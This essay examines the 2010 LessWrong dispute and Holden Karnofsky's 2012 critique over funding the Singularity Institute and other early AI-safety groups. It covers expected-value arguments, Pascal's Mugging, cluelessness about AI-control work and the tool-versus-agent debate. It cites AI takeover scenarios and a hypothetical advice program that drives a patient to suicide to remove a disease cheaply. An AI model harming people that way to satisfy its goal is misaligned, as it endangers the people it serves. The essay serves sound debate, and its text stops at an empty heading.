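# Does it make sense to defund the few organisations working to prevent unfriendly AI?

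## The 2010 dispute over funding the Singularity Institute

Unfriendly AI is a very powerful artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, so building it would be a catastrophe. The term dates from the 2000s, and most writers now say "misaligned AI". Friendly AI is a very powerful AI whose designers have made its goals agree with what humans value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the reasoning behind the two terms in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. An AI much more intelligent than people could reshape the world to suit its goals, and people could not stop it. The things humans value are a tiny subset of the goals such a machine might have, so designers who are not very careful about its goals will build an unfriendly AI.

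Anyone who accepts that reasoning will consider unfriendly AI an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2010 only a few people worked on preventing it, most of them in two small organisations that relied on donations. That July, commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, argued over whether donors should fund either one.

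One of the two was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a US charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) that it cost about $500,000 a year to run and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. It had four full-time employees with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, the highest being that of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also had a group of fellows who got room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. Employees and fellows worked on questions such as how a program could keep rewriting its own code while keeping one overall goal. They also tried to publish in academic journals, ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit, and hoped eventually to assemble a team that would build a Friendly AI. The institute had also founded LessWrong, the forum where its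 critics were making their case.

The institute's money came from a few people. *SIAI* (2011), a would-be donor's review of the institute's tax filings, found that three men gave a total of $323,000 in 2007: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). It also found that the institute's assets would not cover a year of spending.

The other organisation was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which studied many threats to humanity besides AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, it began in 2005 with money from that school, then called the James Martin 21st Century School after its benefactor. Martin gave on a larger scale than the Singularity Institute's donors. The school's *Summer Newsletter 2010* reported on his pledge of $50 million to match other people's gifts to the school as a whole.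 Even so, the institute stayed small. Its full-time research team reached seven in late 2012, its largest size up to then, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

### "Who else is there?"

An early form of the argument for funding these groups appeared under a recruiting notice in May 2010, two months before the July dispute. The Singularity Institute brought in volunteers for stays of a week to three months. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) had offered them room, board and airfare, but no stipend. The May notice described the institute's work as the world's most important task and the number of people doing it as frighteningly small. One reader asked how the institute could be confident that its influence on the future would be good, and that it outweighed whatever good the same resources could do in the present.

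A commenter answered that the real issue was whether the reader believed in the threat at all. Someone who did not believe in it needed a more basic conversation, while someone who did had to ask "who else is there?" The commenter thought other AI researchers treated the ethics of their work as something to settle quickly before getting back to the interesting part. The commenter did not promise that the institute would succeed, but argued that a good outcome would be blind luck unless somebody took responsibility for it, and that nobody else came close to doing so.

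This is a fairly strong argument for having some such organisation, but the case for a particular one also requires that it do the work competently and that nobody better would take its place. The commenter did assert that the institute had a sensible plan, but relied mostly on its being the only group in its field, which doesn't show that it was good at the job. The reader was not persuaded, and suggested among other things that the institute's warnings might prevent the small early accident that would have frightened governments into regulating.

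### The exchange of July 2010

The July dispute began with a LessWrong post, *One reason why capitalism is much maligned*, in which the user multifoliaterose argued that people misjudge markets because they think of the world's wealth as fixed. The post mentioned that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos made more in 2009 than all ten million residents of Chad combined.

Another user, Roko, took up the example, arguing that Bezos's spending on space travel advanced the whole human race, while poor fathers in Africa spent their spare income on drink, cigarettes and prostitutes. He said only the super-rich had shown that they could devote large sums to the greater good. As part of his evidence, he wrote that Thiel had given the Singularity Institute more than everyone else combined, and that Martin paid for almost all of the Future of Humanity Institute. The claim about Thiel looks too strong for the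 years with available figures. Thiel gave well under half of what the three large donors contributed in 2007, and the $250,000 that staff reported to Karnofsky, though a lot for one donor, was between a third and a half of a year's income.

multifoliaterose thought the super-rich had an appalling record. He cited US tax figures for 2007, in which the 400 largest taxpayers deducted about $11 billion for charity out of $138 billion of income, or 8%. Then he added, almost in passing, that it was not clear that funding the two institutes had positive expected value. (Expected value is the average of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) The billionaires soon dropped out of the conversation and this remark took it over.

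Roko replied that he could not imagine how anyone reached such a conclusion. Somebody argued that the Singularity Institute was more likely than the average charity to produce an unfriendly AI. This had some basis, since the institute hoped to see a powerful AI built and few charities do. Roko answered with the argument in dispute, that if unfriendly AI is possible, it makes even less sense to remove "the only people whose aim is to prevent that". Researchers were already trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and they put little weight on safety. The wider AI field did not take the risk seriously.

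Roko argued that the danger comes mainly from people who will carry on regardless of what happens to the two institutes. Since the institutes are the only groups trying to counter the danger, removing them would leave nobody working against it. He assumed, without saying so, that a group that aims to reduce the danger actually does reduce it, and his critics immediately challenged that assumption.

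The commenter who had raised the risk of the institute building unfriendly AI itself replied that its people could have the right aim and still be dangerously deluded, though they probably were not. Another commenter described a scenario in which Friendly AI is impossible and a near miss does more harm than an obvious failure. Roko's side answered that a sane institute would discover such a problem, publish the reasons and campaign for a ban on AI. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the research programme might be mistaken, but a weak one to the suggestion that the researchers might be deluded, because deluded researchers would fail to notice the problem. Roko's side also argued that inventing an unlikely chain of circumstances in which an act does harm does not show that the act is harmful on average.

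### The complaint about accountability

multifoliaterose himself was worried about something more ordinary than delusion. He thought that what the institutes were trying to do had very high expected value. His doubt was about charities that nobody holds to account, and he had it from GiveWell's *Small, unproven charities*, a blog post that Karnofsky wrote in May 2009.

Karnofsky compared giving to a new charity with investing in a start-up. A careful investor would want to know the people, the field and the history of similar projects, and would assume that the money was probably lost. But a charity can fail in a way that has no real parallel in business, by raising plenty of money and achieving nothing with it. Its donors feel attached to it and never ask about results, so it goes on for years or decades and "eats up money and human capital" that another organisation could have used. Karnofsky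 told donors to treat this as the default outcome for a new and untested charity, and he set four conditions for funding one:

- The donor knows the field and the people whom the charity serves.
- The donor has looked at similar projects in the past and understands why any of them failed.
- The donor has good reason to trust those in charge. Enough trust can partly make up for gaps in the first two conditions.
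- The charity measures its own impact as well as it reasonably can, and would close if it found that it was failing.

The last condition is the hardest for the Singularity Institute to meet, because nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen. Karnofsky partly conceded this. Three weeks before the LessWrong exchange, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called the risks from AI enormous but declined to call the institute a strong opportunity for donors. When a reader objected that Friendly AI did not suit GiveWell's standard methods, he agreed and said those methods were still a work in progress.

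A critic pointed out under the 2009 post that every charity was once a start-up and that someone had to take the chance. Karnofsky agreed, but said his advice was for casual individual donors, who are badly placed to judge a new venture. Thiel was not a casual donor, having helped to found the Singularity Summit in 2006. The warning therefore applies most to an ordinary LessWrong reader with a few hundred dollars to give, and much less to a billionaire like Thiel, whose giving started the dispute.

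In the thread, a defender of the institutes asked what made them less accountable than other charities. multifoliaterose replied that nothing did, since the standard was low everywhere, but that donors could raise it by insisting. The defender objected that multifoliaterose wanted to shut the institutes down in the hope that something better would replace them. He asked why a newcomer would be any more accountable, and what evidence there was that the existing groups were keeping newcomers out. multifoliaterose had no evidence that they were. On accountability, he pointed to GiveWell, which in its second full year had steered about a million dollars to charities that could show unusual accountability. He took that as a sign that charities would respond if donors made demands.

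He proposed using a donor-advised fund, an account held by a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in, gives up ownership of it and takes any tax deduction straight away, then later recommends which charities should receive it. Donors who cared about existential risk could commit money to the cause now and wait for an organisation that had earned it. Either of the two institutes could receive the money if it became accountable enough.

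This suggestion was popular, even with the other side. One commenter called it remarkably good but complained that it changed the subject, which had been whether money did more good with Thiel than with poor Africans. The complaint was accurate. A donation to the Singularity Institute might look excellent compared with a night out, but not compared with saving the same sum for a better recipient. multifoliaterose had not fully settled his own comparison either. Elsewhere in the thread he preferred charities that improve health in poor countries, such as VillageReach, but when someone asked how those compared with a donor-advised fund for existential risk, he admitted he had not considered it.

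The most serious objection to waiting came from a commenter who worked for the Lifeboat Foundation, a third group concerned with existential risk, which had about $200,000 in funding. The commenter argued that outsiders can judge an aid charity because everyone has some intuitive grasp of food, poverty and incentives, but that even very clever people had to re-educate themselves almost from scratch to work on Friendly AI theory. It made little sense to demand proof of performance from the only people who had done so until a rival wanted to start work. The commenter proposed that donors should then fund the rival and let the groups compete.

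multifoliaterose drew the opposite conclusion from the rarity of the skill. In pure mathematics, which he knew well, the best researchers were more productive than the rest by orders of magnitude. Very few people had yet thought about Friendly AI, and he saw little reason to expect the ablest to be among them. If so, the institute's research counted for much less than whether it attracted better people or put them off. He expected a large research community to make each of its members more productive, and thought that governments might one day pay for the work. Someone warned that a large community had its own danger: if unfriendly AI was far easier to build than the friendly kind, one defector could be enough.

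Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, accepted that the institute's main value lay in drawing attention to the problem and argued that this was sufficient. He said that people seldom arrive at the problem by themselves, and that a visible organisation with visible supporters makes it easier to give it serious time. multifoliaterose answered that the institute might already have reached nearly everyone of the sort it appealed to. They disagreed about whether the next dollar would buy any more attention, and neither had figures. Someone could consistently believe that the institute had done a lot of good by 2010 and that further money would do little.

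### What "removing" the institutes could mean

Roko wrote of removing people, and multifoliaterose of where to send a donation. Much of the heat came from the distance between the two. At least four different things were in play:

- Not donating. The donor gives elsewhere and the organisation carries on with its other supporters. This was multifoliaterose's position when he compared the institute with health charities. Karnofsky later divided it further, borrowing from stockbrokers: a "hold" meant that existing donors should continue and new ones stay away, and a "sell" meant that nobody should give.
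- Holding money back on conditions. The donor-advised fund belongs here. The money stays committed to the cause, and the organisation can still win it.
- Closing one group. Its staff disperse, and the work goes on only if someone else takes it up. multifoliaterose never asked for this, though a defender of the institutes accused him of wanting to shut both.
- Ending all such work. Nobody in the thread proposed it, yet it is the case that Roko's phrase about "the only people" describes.

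Roko's argument is most convincing against the last of these. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, made the same comparison in a conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and said that even if it was too early to build tools against it, "sitting and doing nothing" was much worse. The argument is much weaker against a donor who keeps the money in a fund for the same purpose, because that donor is still doing something.

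The four differed less in practice in 2010 than they appear to in principle. An organisation with less than a year's spending in reserve, and perhaps half its income from one man, could close because a few donors separately decided to wait. A fund would have preserved their money, but it would not have kept the researchers together in the meantime. Only two or three such groups existed, so closing one would have ended much of the work.

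multifoliaterose's own view moved during the summer. In July, after some pressing, he put the expected value of funding the institutes near zero and called his belief unstable. By August, in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he held that donations to the Singularity Institute did harm on balance, because its staff's claims were discrediting the cause.

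## How the argument works in terms of expected value

Roko's sentence leaves out several steps. In full, his argument runs:

1. Unfriendly AI is possible, and it would be a catastrophe.
2. Other people are trying to build powerful AI and will carry on whatever happens to the safety organisation.
3. The organisation aims to prevent unfriendly AI.
4. The organisation succeeds in lowering the risk.
5. Nobody would take over its work if it closed.
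6. Its money has no better use against the same risk.
7. So removing the organisation would do more harm than good.

Roko argued for the first three premises and assumed the rest. He said that the institutes were the only groups with this aim, but that is a weaker claim than saying nobody would take over their work, because a new group might appear once donors were looking for someone else to fund. A critic can agree with everything he said and still reject the conclusion, either because they doubt that the organisation lowers the risk or because they think a successor or another recipient would do more.

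### The formula

The value of keeping the organisation is:

L × (P_removed − P_kept) − c

An organisation is worth keeping if (P_removed − P_kept) × L − c is positive. L is the loss if a catastrophe happens, P_removed is the chance of a catastrophe without the organisation, and P_kept is the chance with it. The cost, c, is the good the same money would do elsewhere, in the same units as L.

In a later LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a commenter gave almost the same rule in words, replying to someone who had defended the Singularity Institute as the only body paying attention to unfriendly AI. The commenter said a donor should estimate the odds of hostile AI if the institute has little money and if it has a lot, and that the institute's value is proportional to the difference. Being alone in a field doesn't make that difference large, or even positive. Showing that a catastrophe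 is likely doesn't establish much about the difference either. If the chance is 50% with the organisation and 50% without it, the organisation hasn't reduced the risk.

P_removed depends on whether a successor would take over the organisation's work. If a successor would do the work equally well, the two probabilities are nearly equal and closing the organisation changes little. If the successor would do it better, closing the organisation lowers the risk, even though the organisation was doing some good.

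How much would be lost by defunding the Singularity Institute depends on what the donor would do with the money instead. VillageReach, a health charity, would save some number of lives, and that number doesn't depend on L, the loss from an AI catastrophe. If L is large enough, even a modest reduction in risk outweighs those lives. The donor-advised fund that multifoliaterose proposed would hold money for future work on the same risk, so its value is also L multiplied by a reduction in risk. L therefore drops out of the comparison between the fund and the institute, and the better choice is whichever reduces the risk more per dollar. A large L is a strong reason to prefer the institute to VillageReach, provided that the institute's work reduces the risk, but no reason to prefer it to the fund.

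### A worked example

A hypothetical organisation has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a 10% chance of raising it by 0.3 points, and a 40% chance of having no effect. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points (0.05 minus 0.03). If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction saves an expected 1.6 million lives.

The table shows what happens as the chance of harm goes up and everything else stays the same.

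| Chance of raising the risk | Average reduction (points) | Average increase (points) | Net effect on risk | Lives, if L is eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 lower | 1.6 million saved |
| One in six | 0.05 | 0.05 | none | none |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 higher | 800,000 lost |

In the bottom row, the organisation is two and a half times as likely to help as to harm, but the world would still be better off without it. Counting future generations as well might make L a thousand times larger, in which case the top row would show 1.6 billion lives saved and the bottom row 800 million lost. A larger L makes it more important to know whether the organisation does more good than harm, but it doesn't help us find out.

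Commenters on the GiveWell blog discussed this argument in August 2010. Paul Crowley asked how even the most efficient charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Ian Turner replied that this depended on being confident that the second charity's work was effective, and raised the possibility that it would bring about the end of life while trying to reduce the risk. multifoliaterose, commenting as Jonah S., agreed with Turner.

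Crowley answered that a donor doesn't need to be confident, only to believe that the charity lowers the risk on average by more than a negligible amount. Multifoliaterose rightly agreed. The organisation in the top row of the table has a 10% chance of doing serious harm and still deserves funding. But multifoliaterose added that in practice donors have to be especially careful to check that an organisation is making a positive difference. The table supports this, because the expected value goes from positive to negative somewhere between a 10% and a 20% chance of harm, and few people could say with any confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

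### Whether the harm scenarios are contrived

In July 2010 Roko's side complained that one scenario of harm was contrived. It had four parts:

- Friendly AI is impossible.
- AI improves itself slowly and with difficulty, so people have time to react.
- Humanity can therefore prevent superhuman AI altogether, for instance by banning it.
- An almost friendly AI is worse than an obviously hostile one, because people are less likely to destroy it in time.

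In that world, an institute that tried to build Friendly AI would be steering towards the most dangerous kind of failure.

Some made-up probabilities show how much the four conditions together lower the scenario's probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Friendly AI is impossible, a 50% chance that improvement is slow, a 20% chance that a ban could then work, and a 30% chance that near misses are worse. (Each figure takes the earlier conditions as given, since a ban is easier if progress is slow.) The whole scenario then has a 0.3% chance. For it alone to cancel the benefit in the worked example, the organisation would have to raise the risk by nearly 17 percentage points whenever the scenario came true. Even if each condition had a 50% chance, the scenario would have a chance of about 6%, and a 0.3-point harm would still not cancel the benefit, so the complaint succeeds against this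 scenario.

It is much less effective against simpler routes to harm, which need only one or two things to go wrong. An organisation might publish research that helps people build more capable AI, make an unsafe product look safe enough to sell, or embarrass its own cause.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes another simple route, through warning events, which are AI accidents serious enough to provoke precautions but small enough to recover from. The paper argues that awareness of the risk rose sharply after a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and blames the incident on OpenAI's safety work failing to keep up with its models. It would welcome more such warnings because they might lead governments to act. If they do, safety work that prevents small accidents could also prevent that government action. A LessWrong reader made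 much the same suggestion in May 2010.

The expected harms from separate routes add up, even though each route becomes less likely with every condition it requires. Four independent routes, each with a 5% chance of raising the risk by 0.3 points, contribute 0.06 points of harm on average, slightly more than the 0.05 points of benefit in the example. Benefits also add up. An organisation may help through its research, the people it trains and the attention it draws to the problem, and a critic who lists every way to do harm ought to list those as well. Such lists show that harm is a serious possibility, but someone still has to check how each route has turned out in practice.

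### Models that include a chance of backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has published several cost-effectiveness models in which a project can raise the risk it aims to lower. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, one of its philosophers, Clatterbuck (2024), separated the chance that a project has any effect, the chance and size of a good effect, and the chance that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

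Clatterbuck illustrated this with figures from her colleague Laura Duffy. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. Duffy assumed that a bad effect would be smaller than a good one, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. With these odds, the project does harm on average once a bad effect is about 1.2 times as large as a good one, and in the worked example above it is three times as large.

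Clatterbuck also says in the talk that, in surveys, researchers typically expect an effective project to cut existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. The worked example's reduction of 0.1 percentage points is what a billion dollars would buy at the top of that range. The Singularity Institute spent about a two-thousandth of that sum each year. The first money in an empty field may achieve more than the average, but 1.6 million lives is still not a reasonable estimate of what the institute was achieving.

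In 2023 Rethink Priorities released an online tool that uses simulations to account for the chance that a project backfires. Each simulation draws random values for the uncertain quantities, and in some of them the project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. For a very large project on AI misalignment, costing at least $8 billion, the default settings were a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance that it was good and a 30% chance that it was bad. A bad effect was set to be 30% as large as a good one. With bad effects that small, the project's expected value is positive unless more than three-quarters of its effects are bad, so here too the assumption about size nearly determines the sign.

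Even when the tool modelled a long future and ran 150,000 simulations at a time, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities explained that a few rare outcomes had enormous values, and that the average did settle after billions of simulations. The inputs therefore do determine whether the average is positive or negative, but each run had too few simulations to show which reliably. However, many of the inputs are guesses, and the tool treats them as unrelated to one another. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, the expected value might be massively negative.

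Donors who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about what to do. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) compared a risky project against existential risk with a more cautious one, which was more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire. The risky project had the higher expected value, but it was worse than doing nothing for donors with even a slight aversion to spending money that prevents no catastrophe, or causes one. The cautious project was still better than doing nothing for donors with a slight aversion, but not for those with a moderate one.

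That sort of caution is about the donor's own part in events. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, whoever causes them, has good reason to fund both projects. But if the donor also distrusts the probabilities, funding the risky project can again look worse than not funding it. The model behind a fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 includes eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harm.

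Another way to compare the world with and without a donation is to forecast something easier to observe than a catastrophe. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* considers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026, each with no donation, part of the sum and the full sum. For the campaign group ControlAI, the forecast outcome was a sitting parliamentarian signing its campaign statement. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, it was a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Such forecasts could help a donor judge whether money will produce a signature, but the donor has to find another way to judge whether the signature lowers the risk.

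### Tiny chances and Pascal's Mugging

Some people argue that there is no need to estimate the difference, because if L is large enough, even a tiny chance of helping justifies a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument in the August 2010 discussion because it reminded him of Yudkowsky's thought experiment Pascal's Mugging. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if the victim doesn't pay. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number big enough to outweigh the victim's doubts, so handing over the money has the higher expected value, strictly calculated.

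Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to what he called a mugging, where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, but was supposed to pay anyway because the claimed stakes were so large. The Singularity Institute was such a case for him because he could not comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, however small. He accepted that someone who felt confident of a chance above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

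It also bothered him that the arguments for existential-risk charities seemed equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff. Checking for this is a good test of any argument that relies on L, because an argument that supports a competent organisation and an incompetent one equally strongly gives donors little information about either.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead disagreed with him. He pointed out on the GiveWell blog that one vote in some swing states has about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and that nobody thinks voters are victims of a mugging. By the same reasoning, it could make sense to pay for a 1-in-10-million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point, an average reduction of one in a billion. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that much. He also argued that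 people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum even when they can't name an exact figure. For example, he could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more.

Beckstead noted one weakness in the comparison, which is that a voter acts alongside millions of others and a donor to these charities does not. A second weakness is that a voter knows which candidate the vote will help, but a donor may not know whether a donation will reduce the risk. A donor who is sure that an organisation has at least a one-in-a-million chance of preventing catastrophe may have to admit that it also has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, so a minimum chance of success doesn't set a minimum for the net effect.

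Yudkowsky's side did not rely on tiny chances either. The computer scientist Nick Szabo had warned against "Pascal's scams", his term for movements that ask people to worry about very improbable events with huge consequences. He wrote that a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion seems to justify almost $1 million of effort, but that outside a lottery such a low probability usually comes from poor evidence. A commenter in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* protested that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had explicitly rejected such reasoning and argued that the risks were quite probable. Someone else replied that the institute's work would also have to be likely to avert those risks. The reply is correct, because although P_removed is high on Yudkowsky's view, the case for a donation depends on how far P_kept falls below it.

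### Cluelessness

All of this assumes that a careful donor could make a reasonable guess at whether the expected value is positive or negative. Some philosophers doubt it, and call the problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves of Oxford distinguished a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, an act such as helping a stranger across the road might change who is born centuries later, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be bad rather than good, so a person deciding whether to help can ignore them. In the complex form, there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Funding a safety organisation looks like a complex case.

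Greaves did not conclude that work on AI risk is pointless. In a 2021 paper, she and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, considered people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. They thought no reasonable range would include a probability so low that efforts against AI risk would save only one life per $100,000.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replied that this greatly underestimates how easily such efforts can backfire. His argument concerns unawareness, which goes further than ordinary uncertainty because people have not thought of some possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely, as in "misaligned AI takes over". He proposes calculating each action's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and counting one action as better than another only if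 its expected value is higher under all of them. If it is higher under some and lower under others, he argues, nobody is justified in ranking the two.

He tried this on AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. He scored possible futures on an arbitrary scale. In one pair of estimates, work on control lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points and adds one point to the chance of a future run by benevolent humans. With the takeover scored at 0.7, the work has a net value of +0.0058 if the benevolent human future scores 2.0, but −0.0122 if it scores only 0.2. In another pair, the net value is +0.0005 if the work lowers the chance of takeover by half a point and −0.0045 if it raises that chance by half a point, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

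DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up, and that his point is that there are no better ones. In the first pair, the work does harm if the human future scores below about 1.4, because only half of the probability taken from the takeover goes to that future, and nearly all the rest goes to futures that score zero. But this depends on scoring the takeover as high as 0.7. A donor who mainly wants humanity to survive would score it near zero, and the work would then have positive expected value with either score for the human future. The second pair is harder to dismiss, because there the work raises the risk that it is supposed to lower.

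DiGiovanni (2026) answers objections to his view in *Cluelessness*. MacAskill and others have suggested that since nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, people should treat the good and bad ones as cancelling out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this is different from knowing that the two sides balance exactly, and that each newly discovered effect gives people a reason to change their view of the effects still undiscovered. Others object that a donor has to do something with the money, so any two options must be comparable. He replies that being forced to choose does not provide an impartial reason for either choice.

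A third objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo, is that people face the same difficulties in everyday decisions and manage perfectly well. He responds that in everyday matters people understand the causes and have a record of success, whereas people trying to improve the long-term future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. This is his strongest argument, although it makes the dispute partly factual. People can investigate, for example, whether a given organisation has sped up AI development, and they can learn something from the answer without knowing the fate of the whole universe.

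Even if DiGiovanni is right that nobody can say whether an organisation does more good than harm, his argument does not favour defunding, because nobody can say whether closing it would do more good than harm either. He also argues that stopping other people's projects can risk a large loss, since a project that is impossible to rank against doing nothing may still be extremely valuable under some reasonable estimates. He thinks other moral reasons, such as rules against dishonesty, still apply. He allows that someone could accept most of his argument and still see a case for saving resources until they understand the situation better, which is roughly what multifoliaterose wanted donors to do in 2010.

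## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 case for withholding money

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the fullest argument that a donor who cares about AI risk should not fund the group devoted to reducing it. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which donors had repeatedly asked to evaluate the institute, and his earlier blog post on small charities had shaped multifoliaterose's doubts. He considered preventing human extinction a fairly promising cause. He advised against funding the institute because he thought its approach to AI was more dangerous than ordinary software development, and because its staff had not shown that they could do the job.

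Karnofsky sent the institute a draft first. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, answered that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to rebut clearly in writing. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, also read the draft. Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky each published a long reply that summer.

### Whether a "Friendly" AI would be safe

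Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the institute had done everything it hoped to do. In this scenario, it has built an AI far more intelligent than people, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked a formal argument that the AI's goals are Friendly. Karnofsky put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AI on.

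He took part of his reasoning from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had compared the problem to cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers publish security proofs and later find mistakes in the proofs or in their definitions of security. Karnofsky thought an AI's designers could go wrong in more ways than that. They might write their values down correctly and then discover that the values were catastrophic. Or the AI might have good goals but mistaken beliefs about the world, and nobody would notice the mistake until the AI had already changed a great deal. Complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and try again, and the institute's plan allowed no second try. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure.

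The 90% applies only if the institute launches such an AI, and Karnofsky thought its work was far more likely to have no effect. But he had reason to take the possibility seriously, because staff had told him in February 2011 that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that they seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) well before any other group. Most charities that fail only waste money, but this one could do great harm if it built a powerful AI and failed to make it friendly.

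In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how anyone could know the 90% in advance. He argued that the human mind is complicated but finite, so the number of traps is finite too, and asked what 100 sane experts were bound to miss. He also denied treating proof as a guarantee. He argued that most goals designers could prove stable would still kill everyone, so the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. He claimed only that an AI might work with such a proof and would certainly fail without one.

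Muehlhauser agreed that the task was very hard, but said that not attempting it was worse, because then people would almost certainly get an unfriendly AI. A 90% chance of disaster counts against the plan only if there is a safer alternative, so he thought Karnofsky's first objection depended on the second, which offered one. Karnofsky disagreed, because there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet. Muehlhauser's logic is sound, since 90% is a big improvement if the chance of disaster is otherwise 99%. Still, the possibility of undiscovered approaches is a good reason to wait, and a group that hopes to finish before everybody else can't wait for long.

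### Tools and agents

The alternative that Karnofsky had in mind was "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the user the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described tools and agents as programs that share a first step and differ in the second:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
2. A tool displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

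If a programmer can separate the two steps, they can leave out the one that acts. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software was, or could easily be, a tool, and he expected the same of AGI. Users could inspect a tool's reasoning without fearing deception, because the program would have no goal that deceiving them could serve. Such a tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent, and make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

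Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed that AGI would be an agent, and that it encouraged people to build one. This led to his harshest conclusion, that the institute's work would increase the risk of extinction if it changed the risk at all. In the earlier formula, he thought P_kept was probably equal to P_removed, and higher if not.

Karnofsky responded to three arguments that tools would not be enough. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code and becomes an agent along the way. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data, and he answered that it could recommend what to collect and wait for permission. The third argument was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also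 ignore the institute's theories, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

Yudkowsky answered that a safe tool would need the same experts as a safe agent. Either program has to model the world, find the user in that model and work out what the user wants. Explaining a plan is also hard. If a program recommends a DNA sequence and says that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check how the protein folds. Designers could require explanations that people understand and predictions that come true, but a LessWrong reader had found a way for a program to meet both requirements and still do harm. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

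Yudkowsky denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. Famous AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of them as the obvious solution, and each of the institute's other critics considered a different solution obvious. He also disputed that software naturally gives advice, since a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He concluded that the world needed full-time specialists to compare such designs, much as donors need specialists like Karnofsky to compare charities.

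Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise in a comment under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested that a program could calculate AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about it, and that people could keep adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows how those programs represent the world. Its designers can tell it to maximise something about that input but not something in the outside world, which he called an unsolved problem.

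Yudkowsky was right that human approval is little protection when people can't judge what they are approving. That makes tools less safe than Karnofsky supposed, but it doesn't make them as dangerous as agents. Yudkowsky said he had not got far in working out exactly how much safety human approval adds. Muehlhauser's reply relied more on incentives. He argued that because agents are powerful, even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

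### How much had to be true

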